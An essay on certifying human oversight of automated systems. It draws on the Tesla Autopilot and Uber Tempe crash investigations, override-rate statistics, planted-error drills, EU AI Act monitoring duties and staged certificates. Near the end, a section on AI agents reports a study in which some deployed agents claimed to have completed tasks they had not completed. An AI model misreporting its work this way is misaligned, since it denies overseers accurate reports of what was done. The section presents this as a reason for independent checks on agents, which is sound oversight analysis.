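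NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot covered 956 crashes reported by 30 August 2023. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) explains that investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. They sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes | The problem with supervision |
|---|---|---|
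| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | An attentive driver had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe |
| The car left the road after the driver had cancelled Autosteer | 111 | The driver seems to have cancelled it by accident |
| The car left a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 | The driver used Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations |

At least 13 of these crashes were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), that time was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

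Tesla's cars checked whether drivers were engaged, mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, and warned those who did not seem to be. The drivers in these crashes satisfied Tesla's criteria but were not watching the road. An assessor would have found a working monitor, but it was wrong to assume that a driver who satisfied the monitor was supervising the car.

The 111 accidental cancellations are an even bigger problem for a checklist, because the override worked in those crashes. A driver who pushed the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 cases investigators studied in detail, 43 ended in a crash within five seconds. The driver had the authority to steer and had used it, but apparently did not know the car had stopped steering. Other manufacturers' systems let drivers adjust the steering and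 then resumed lane centring without further action. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part at all. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

Better checks before sale could have found some of this. Testers could have filmed drivers' eyes and compared the recordings with the monitor's output, or nudged the wheel and asked drivers who was steering. The weakness was publicly known long before the recall. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*, a Reuters report, notes that the NTSB had criticized Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" in 2020, after a fatal crash in 2018. But no test before sale could have established how a driver would behave after two years of uneventful commuting,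 in a car whose software Tesla kept changing. Choosing a bad monitor was a failure of the first inference, and testers could have caught it. The gradual loss of attention was a failure of the third inference, from control at approval to control in later use, where a better test would only have made the prediction less uncertain.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million affected cars and sent them new software meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA already knew of 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars with the new software.

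One optional part of the remedy let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of a lever. According to a letter from NHTSA, owners of updated cars had to find this setting in a menu, and testers could switch it on or off while driving. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the testers also covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

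By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers watch the road more than before. As of October 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy works. It is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, and in March it expanded that inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

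### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) criticizes the state for having no safety-focused process for approving tests of such systems.

The operator would still have done well on a checklist for supervisors. She had a valid licence and had completed a three-week training programme with written and driving tests. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She could take control immediately by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob. A camera filmed her, and company rules required her to hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and not to use a phone.

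The camera footage shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The recordings show the following sequence for the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
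| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in its path | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 miles an hour | Begins to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This flaw resembles that of the imaginary car that stops for painted crossings instead of people. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict where she was going.

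Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had the car wait a second before braking hard. Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in emergencies, but the engineers did not have the car alert her during that second. They had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, since the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

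Even so, the operator had a clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The false assumptions were that a trained operator would keep watching and that the company would find out if she did not. Uber could check the video but rarely did, and when it did, it was usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators through those checks who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. That autumn the company had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, reasoning that a new tablet made it simple enough for one person to do both jobs.

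Before road testing, Uber's engineers could have checked the software better by sending motorized dummies across the automated car's path. Uber already used these dummies on a closed course to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers.

No examination at the end of the operator's training, however hard, could have established that she would still be watching the road nine months later, because trainees watch the road when an examiner is beside them. Someone had to observe operators on ordinary shifts. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and monitored their attention in real time.

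### Where the blame goes

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to the nearest human after such an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In a 2019 paper, Elish developed the idea from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The NTSB compares that flight with the 737 MAX accidents because in each the crew faced a series of alerts that did not help them find the right procedure.

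The Tempe case partly fits Elish's description. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Courts, rather than the NTSB, assign fault and legal liability. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

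She broke a rule she knew about and probably could have prevented the death, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Elish's idea is still useful because blaming her doesn't settle what her managers should answer for. They chose to remove her colleague and left the video largely unwatched.

In certification, a list of component properties can help create a moral crumple zone. A file that records a working override, a trained operator and her signature on the phone policy makes it easy to assign fault after a crash, but it doesn't show that she had a realistic chance of preventing it. An assessor who applies the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability has to estimate that chance before anyone signs off on the system.

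*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* cites an evaluation that used post-crash analyses to assess meaningful human control of commercial driving systems. It found that drivers often don't know how well the car can react, or how well they can react themselves. Manufacturers frequently use disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility, and tracing then fails as it did with the weapon's programmers and commanders. The simulator researchers object that such analyses miss the details of how driver and car interact from moment to moment. This is fair, although the Tempe recordings show where the operator was looking second by second.

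In that case, tracking clearly failed because the car and its operator together did not respond to a person in the road. Tracing is harder to judge. The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash, and her training had covered the system's limitations. But an analyst would want to know whether anyone had told her that the car would wait one second in an emergency without alerting her. The engineers who designed the delay understood it, but they weren't supervising operators. Uber's test division had no safety manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

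None of the three accidents tests the second inference, from constituent conditions to meaningful control, because tracking had failed in all three systems. To challenge that inference, investigators would have to find a case in which tracking and tracing both held and people still lacked control.

### What accidents cannot show

Accidents provide real counterexamples to lists of features, in addition to invented ones like the drowsy driver and the unreadable display. The 737 MAX accidents show that a working override, a written procedure and a trained crew are not sufficient for control, and the Tempe crash shows that a working override, a trained supervisor and a camera are not sufficient either. An assessor can apply her own checklist to these cases, and if it would have passed either system, the checklist is not sufficient.

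Accident investigations can't be used to estimate how often control fails, because investigators select accidents for failure. NHTSA's figure of 82%, for example, is a share of crashes, and most drivers who braked in time avoided crashing, so they aren't in the file. Such a figure reveals little about drivers in general, as a hypothetical example of two groups of drivers who come upon a stopped lorry shows.

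| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who come upon the lorry | 10,000 | 200 |
| Drivers who crash | 100 | 100 |
| Drivers who crash after braking late or not at all | 82 | 82 |
| Their share of crashes | 82% | 82% |
| Their share of all drivers | 0.82% | 41% |

Investigators would receive the same 100 crash reports from either group. They would need the total number of encounters to tell a rare lapse from a common one, but nobody counts encounters that end well.

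Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla's cars need a working antenna and a mobile signal to report a crash, and Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and other manufacturers, and based its finding partly on how individual crashes happened.

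Control can also fail without an accident. About 23 minutes before the crash in Tempe, on her first lap of the route, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. It was her longest glance of the trip, and it had no consequences. Counting only crashes misses nearly all such lapses, while an assessor who reads only crash reports may conclude that supervisors hardly ever pay attention.

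Successes are just as easy to miss. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed kept control despite the faulty sensor, but the NTSB's report covers their flight because the next one killed 189 people. If the mechanics had replaced the sensor correctly that night, Boeing's assumption about pilots might have appeared to pass a test.

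## Evidence from operation: monitoring, records and drills

The Lion Air crew who landed safely on 28 October 2018 had used the cutout switches, but Indonesian investigators found that the aircraft's maintenance log mentioned neither their use nor the stick shaker. The next day's crew took over without learning how the previous crew had kept control. Interventions like this are valuable evidence because they come from ordinary users in routine operation, but they can serve as evidence only if somebody reports them.

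Tests before approval can't replace evidence from operation. When a car has been on sale for six months, nobody can yet observe how drivers behave in their third year with it. A claim about control in later use therefore needs evidence from that period, and regulators already require companies to collect some.

### What companies have to report

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. A provider must actively and systematically collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*, text as of 27 July 2026). Those requirements include Article 14, on human oversight, so the maker of a hiring tool arguably has to find out whether people can still oversee it. But Article 72 does not mention overrides or the people who make them. Since Article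 14 is mostly about design, the maker might argue that the tool still complies because the override button still works.

The data "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 separately requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. Neither article requires the supermarket to report how many rankings its officer reviewed or how long she spent on each. The European Commission could fill this gap in the template for monitoring plans that it must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements start to apply to hiring software. Sensitive operational data from police forces are exempt, so outsiders may learn least about oversight in policing, where mistakes can lead to an arrest.

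UN vehicle regulations go further by combining approval before sale with monitoring on the road. Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, covers automated lane keeping. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that these systems drive the car in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. Each car has to store time-stamped events, including requests for the driver to take over and the driver's overrides by steering or braking. Investigators can read these records after a crash, but a record stored in one car doesn't show how often overrides happen across a fleet. A British proposal from May 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, which would then have to share the information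 within 14 days.

Regulation 171 covers systems that assist a driver who must supervise constantly, so it is closer to the handover car. The original version, on EUR-Lex, requires the manufacturer to notify the authority as soon as practical of any safety-critical occurrence it learns of, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system was a cause. It must also send a report at least once a year containing the following:

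| Item in the yearly report | What it reveals about drivers |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical occurrences | Little, without further investigation |
| Number of cars, and distance driven with the system active or passive | How much they use the system |
| Driver unavailability responses | How often the car treated a driver as unavailable |
| Times the system switched itself off, by cause | How often they had to take over because the car gave up |
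| Share of distance with the driver's speed limit set above the system's | How often they chose to allow a higher speed |

The yearly report has no item for how often drivers took over on their own initiative, for example after noticing a danger the car had missed. If the situation with the motorcyclist in the Delft experiment occurred on a real road and the driver steered away, the report would not have to include it. The authority and the manufacturer can agree on additional information, so an authority could ask for these figures.

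The regulation lets the authority withdraw approval if a manufacturer does not comply with the validation requirements, which include monitoring. In June 2026 governments adopted a further series of amendments to Regulation 171, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the proposal mentions better monitoring of disengaged drivers and periodic reports with specific metrics.

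At the same session, governments approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as a shared method for validating such vehicles. The same requirements appear in both UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 does not seem to be in force yet. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. UN News said it would take effect in about a month, but the later date fits the underlying treaty, which gives governments six months to object.

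The new rules require continuous monitoring of performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the global technical regulation as requiring a safety management system, tests, a safety case (an assurance case about safety) and reporting after deployment. The summary mentions no measure of human intervention, which is understandable for a car without a driver. But people may still supervise such cars remotely, and a certifier of human control would want to know how well they do it.

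### What an override rate can mean

Even a regulator that received a record of every override would have trouble interpreting the total. Supervisors who rarely override the software may be getting good advice, or they may have stopped reading it. If they override often, the advice may be bad, or they may distrust good advice.

If $e$ is again the software's error rate, and $h$ and $f$ are the shares of its wrong and right answers that a supervisor overrides, her override rate is

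$$r = e\,h + (1-e)\,f.$$

In the table, which uses invented figures, two pairs of offices have the same override rates but very different results. The decisions are all yes-or-no, so overturning a wrong answer makes it right.

| Office | Software wrong | Errors caught | Sound answers overturned | Override rate | Final decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, attentive staff | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
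| Poor software, inattentive staff | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Bad software, attentive staff | 20% | 90% | 1% | 19% | 2.8% |
| Good software, distrustful staff | 1% | 90% | 18% | 19% | 18% |

An auditor who required an override rate of at least 5% as proof of vigilance would fail the best office and pass the worst. The requirement would also encourage officers below the quota to overturn a few sound rankings to meet it.

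Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If overrides halve in the month after an update, the officers may be checking less because they were told the new model is better, though the company will probably credit the update.

### Planted errors and unannounced drills

The equation has three unknowns, and an employer can measure two of them by planting cases whose right answers it knows. Planted errors give $h$, and planted sound cases give $f$. The employer can then solve for the third:

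$$e = \frac{r - f}{h - f}.$$

In the second office, staff catch 10% of the planted errors and overturn none of the planted sound cases. Since their override rate is 1%, the software must be wrong about 10% of the time. Planted errors therefore show how well people supervise and let the employer estimate how often the software fails in real cases, which it could not do from the override rate alone.

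This only works if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If the staff of the second office caught half of the planted errors but still only a tenth of the real ones, the employer would overestimate how many real errors they catch. It would also estimate that the software was wrong 2% of the time, when the true rate was 10%.

Airports have used planted errors for years, through a technique called threat image projection. Their X-ray machines can insert the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the machine then shows whether she caught a test image or missed one. Supervisors can therefore measure each screener's detection rate during her normal work, without an examiner present.

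Authorities keep most of these rates secret, but related figures are public. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover inspectors had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The detection rate was therefore 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%.

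The two results measure different things because the volunteers only had to look at pictures, while the inspectors tested whole checkpoints, including body scanners and hand searches. The inspectors may also have known the checkpoints' weaknesses. A screener could do well on projected images at a checkpoint that lets most inspectors through. A certifier therefore needs planted images to assess the screener and undercover visits to assess the checkpoint.

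Wolfe's figures also suggest that planting errors changes the detection rate being measured. A screener may never see a real bomb in her career, but if the machine shows her a false threat every few hundred bags, she sees threats more often and probably notices a larger share of them. This helps safety but complicates certification, because a detection rate from a period with test images doesn't apply to a period without them. A certificate that relies on such a rate should therefore require the test images to continue. The images also have to change, or screeners will learn to recognize them.

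Hiring software would be easy to test this way. The supermarket could add nine fictional applicants with unjustifiably low rankings to each Monday's 900 applications, and no real applicant would lose a job if the officer missed them. After a year it would have about 450 results. If she had caught 70%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about four percentage points either side, which is narrow enough to show a large fall in her detection rate since the previous year.

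A car maker has less freedom to run drills. It can request an unnecessary takeover on an empty stretch of road and let the automation carry on if the driver doesn't respond, but it can't steer customers towards motorcyclists to test whether they notice. Takeover drills therefore cover only failures that the car detects and alerts the driver to. For silent failures, which the driver has to notice herself, a certifier still depends on simulators and on overrides in real traffic.

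Staff also talk to each other, so when the first officer in a building finds a fictional applicant, her colleagues will soon know that a test is under way. Only the results from before her discovery show how they normally work. Running a few tests at a time throughout the year works better than an annual test week because staff can't tell when to be careful.

### When a log cannot answer

Providers of high-risk systems will also have logs, since Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to record events automatically. In the technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that such a log can satisfy this duty without showing that anybody could have intervened.

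His argument concerns yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person was able to stop a certain action. A record answers a question of this kind only if there is some procedure that gets the right answer from the record alone. If the same log could exist both in a case where the person was able to intervene and in one where she wasn't, no such procedure exists. Janssen infers that the record must contain two things:

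- a classification that connects the recorded events to the legal category, for example one that marks an entry as a decision to reject;
- the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at that moment and how long they had to use it.

Suppose the hiring tool's log shows that it ranked an applicant last at 9:14 and that his rejection went out at 9:15 under the officer's user name. The officer may have read the file for a minute and agreed. She may also have needed a manager's approval to override the ranking that week, or the software may have sent the rejection automatically after sixty seconds. To distinguish these cases, the log would also have to record when the file appeared on her screen, when the decision became irreversible, and what permissions she had at 9:14.

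A tamper-evident log doesn't help with this, because it proves only that nobody altered the entries. Janssen distinguishes this integrity from being able to answer the question from the log, and predicts that recording more events of the same kind will help less and less.

The argument is close to true by definition, because Janssen's "bare" log is one that lacks the relevant information. He admits that the criterion would be trivial if the records in use already contained what it requires. He has designed, but not yet run, an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, one from a bare log, one from a log with added relations, and one from a fully classified record. Auditors can still apply the criterion by taking one applicant rejected last month and trying to establish from the record whether the officer could have stopped the rejection.

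Failing this exercise wouldn't prove that control was absent, because investigators can combine a log with other sources, as the NTSB did in Tempe when it compared the car's data with the video of the operator. Passing it isn't enough to establish control either. The Tempe operator had authority over the car and at least 5.6 seconds to use it, and a record of both would have satisfied the criterion even while she looked down. Janssen claims only that such information is necessary, and he notes that a record can satisfy his criterion and be false. He also excludes statistical properties, so even an ideal record of one decision doesn't show how often the officer catches errors.

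Weapons add the difficulty that armed forces won't publish their records. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way around this in a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons. Their idea was that states should keep records of each engagement as evidence that an accountable person had controlled it, and use cryptography to protect those records from later changes. In outline it works like this:

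1. After an attack, the military stores what the operator saw, what she ordered and when, and who was responsible.
2. A computer calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Nobody can work out the contents from the code.
3. The military deposits the code with an international body and keeps the file secret.
4. If there is a well-founded complaint, the military shows the file to inspectors, who recalculate the code and compare it with the deposited one.

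A state could not rewrite its account of an attack after learning that the target was a school. It could still write a false account at the start or deposit no code, although the absence of a code for an attack that witnesses saw would be suspicious. If the record was honest, its times would show whether the operator had forty minutes or four seconds to consider the target. Inspectors could also interview the person named as responsible and ask what the weapon was unable to recognize. This would be some evidence about tracing, which override rates and drills mostly do not measure.

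### When there is no intervention to observe

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, create a further problem because a person may supervise one without ever interrupting it. In the main example from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the head of a research group uses an agent to handle her correspondence. It answers messages, arranges meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each one would take up the time she bought the agent to save.

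The paper proposes that she exercise control beforehand by writing a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must ask her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She still intervenes when the agent refers something to her, but in a quiet month she may not intervene at all, and an assessor can infer almost nothing about her control from that.

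The problem is often a pattern across decisions rather than any single decision. In the paper's example, the agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. Suppose that in one month it declines 16 of 40 requests from students (40%) and 16 of 160 from everyone else (10%). She would object to this difference if she saw it, though she might have approved each refusal on its own. She can see it only if the record shows which senders were students, which is the sort of classification Janssen asks for.

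An assessor would therefore look for evidence of whether the inspections took place, what they found and whether the agent behaved differently afterwards. The paper concedes that people could turn all of this into "oversight theatre", with a well-written agenda and a regular schedule of inspections that change nothing. The assessor could also test for this with planted errors, such as adding a month of fictional refusals with an obvious bias to the records and seeing whether the researcher finds the bias. He could also send the agent a message that it ought to refer to her, then check whether the agent does so and whether she gives the message any thought.

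The agent's own reports are a poor basis for inspection. The paper cites a study in which some deployed agents reported completing tasks that they hadn't completed. An inspector should therefore check the agent's account against an independent source, such as the mail server. The paper also requires that a person be able to read the record in practice, so a million machine-readable justifications would not be enough. It concludes that people should postpone using a high-risk agent that can't yet meet conditions like these. A certifier could likewise refuse a certificate when nobody can inspect what the agent did, even if there have been few complaints.

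### How many successes are enough

Operational evidence also accumulates slowly. Suppose a certifier wants to show, with 95% confidence, that people intervene successfully on at least 99.9% of the occasions that require it. If the true rate were only 99.9%, a run of $n$ successes would have probability $0.999^n$. She needs this to be no more than 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2,$$

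so she needs 2,995 successes in a row. If she allows one failure, she needs about 4,740 occasions. The test is also hard to pass. A team that really succeeds 99.99% of the time, ten times better than the requirement, has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 occasions without a failure.

Only occasions that required an intervention count as evidence. The handover car requires an intervention once per thousand hours, and its owner might use the automation for 500 hours a year. The table compares this owner's case with that of a factory where someone has to stop a robot arm once a week, and with that of a large fleet of the same car.

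| | Necessary interventions per year | Time to reach 2,995 |
|---|---|---|
| One car | 0.5 | About 6,000 years |
| One factory | 52 | About 58 years |
| 100,000 cars | 50,000 | About 22 days |

A single site will never demonstrate a 99.9% success rate from its own experience, but 29 consecutive successes are enough to demonstrate 90%, and 299 are enough for 99%. With one unannounced drill a week, the factory could demonstrate 90% in about seven months if nobody failed a drill.

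Human supervisors may be unable to reach 99.9% reliability when they have to notice something rare. A person who catches 70% of errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did with the rarest targets, has less than a 3% chance of catching ten in a row. If an assurance case assumes 99.9% for this kind of task, changing the design, for example so that a car can stop safely by itself, would help more than a longer trial.

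The fleet reaches the number in three weeks, but it demonstrates only an average success rate. Suppose 99% of drivers succeed 99.99% of the time, while the other 1%, who rent the car and can't read the display, succeed 92% of the time. The fleet's overall rate is about 99.91%, which meets the requirement, even though one group of drivers fails about one time in twelve. Data from three weeks in July also don't cover driving in snow. And the fleet's owner has to know about every occasion that required an intervention, including those when the driver noticed nothing and was lucky. Drills avoid this last problem because whoever runs them knows how many occasions required an intervention.

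Strictly, a software update also resets the count to zero, because the 2,995 successes belong to the old version. A maker with 100,000 cars and monthly updates would just about finish each count before the next update. With 10,000 cars, a count would take about seven months, so the maker would never finish one.

Few certifiers would throw away all the earlier evidence because of a corrected spelling mistake in a menu. One compromise is to count each old success at a discount. If every update halves the value of what came before, and the fleet adds $m$ successes per version, the total can never exceed

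$$m\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 2m.$$

The smaller fleet adds about 417 successes a month, so its discounted total stays below 834. That is enough to support a claim of about 99.6%, but not 99.9%, however many years the fleet drives. The discount of one half is arbitrary, and a certifier would have to defend it for each update without relying only on how much code has changed. For example, a better camera doesn't change the alert or the steering, but it may make warnings so rare that drivers stop expecting them.

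Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex) contains the beginnings of such a practice. A manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval, require further tests or insist on a new approval. If the system changed significantly during the year, the yearly report must differentiate the changes. The software also carries an identification number, so an investigator can find out which version a car was running. These rules keep the evidence for different versions separate, which a certifier needs before applying a discount, but they don't set the discount itself.

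### Staged and revocable certificates

The obvious objection to gathering evidence from operation is that it puts the public at risk. If a certifier needs thousands of real handovers to learn whether drivers can manage them, those handovers will expose people who never agreed to take part in a trial, like the woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe.

Companies can reduce this risk by testing as much as possible before the system is used. Hiring software, for example, can run in the background for months while recruiters decide without it. This shows how often the software is wrong without harming anyone, but it doesn't show how recruiters behave once they see the scores. To learn that, the company eventually has to let recruiters use the software.

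A staged certificate limits how many people are exposed at that point. As in the pedestrian tests, $n$ successes in a row put the failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If the next stage involves $g$ times as many handovers, then even at that worst rate one should expect about

$$g\,n \times \frac{3}{n} = 3g$$

failures. The number depends on how fast the trial grows and not on how large it has become, so an authority can decide how many failures it is willing to risk and set the pace accordingly. For the handover car, starting from 59 successful drills on a test track, a year at each stage might look like this:

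| Stage | Handovers in a year | Worst failure rate at the start | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cars | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 20,000 cars | 10,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 100,000 cars | 50,000 | 0.03% | 15 |

If the maker sold 100,000 cars immediately after the track tests, the same calculation would give 2,500 failures in the first year. Most failed handovers end without a crash, but the ratio between the two plans would be similar for crashes. The calculation assumes that no failures occur and that each stage resembles the one before. If either assumption proved false, an authority would have to slow down or stop.

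Staging also helps when drivers' attention declines over time. The first 2,000 drivers reach their third year before anyone else, so if they stop watching the road, the authority can find out while most of the others are still new to the car. But the authority has to keep testing the early drivers after the later stages begin, and a company that is by then selling 100,000 cars may see little reason to pay for this.

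A second supervisor during the first stage would further protect the public, but good results would not show that one supervisor is enough, because two people are more likely to catch an error. Uber removed its second operator without testing how well single operators kept watch. An authority could first allow a few cars to run with one supervisor and compare their results with those of cars that have two.

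Fifty failed handovers are better than 2,500, but staging doesn't answer the complaint that the pedestrians and cyclists around those cars haven't agreed to be exposed to them. The best reply is that refusing to learn from operation wouldn't spare these people, because a permanent certificate based on tests alone exposes them to the same uncertainty without anyone counting the failures. The only way to avoid the risk completely is to keep the system off the road, and for some systems that will be the right decision.

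A staged certificate also needs conditions and a way to revoke it, or it is worth no more than a promise. Similarly, the EU gives some medicines a conditional marketing authorization that lasts one year, and the company has to keep producing data to renew it. For hiring software, the conditions might include a maximum workload, regular tests with planted errors, and a duty to report the results.

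Before any results arrive, the authority should decide how many failures will lead it to suspend the certificate. Otherwise, the company can argue afterwards that each failure should be excused. If the standard is a 99% success rate and a site runs 300 drills a year, the authority could suspend at eight failures. A site that meets the standard exactly would reach eight by chance in only about 1% of years, while a site whose success rate had fallen to 95% would reach it in about 98% of years.

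Revocation is easier for some products than for others. A supermarket can go back to reading applications without the software, at some cost. Withdrawing a car's type approval mainly stops new sales, and cars already on the road keep their software. The authority may have to rely on a remedy like the Autopilot recall, whose effect on drivers' attention remains unclear, or on the manufacturer disabling the function remotely. A certificate could require the manufacturer to be capable of remote disabling from the start and to show in a drill that it works.
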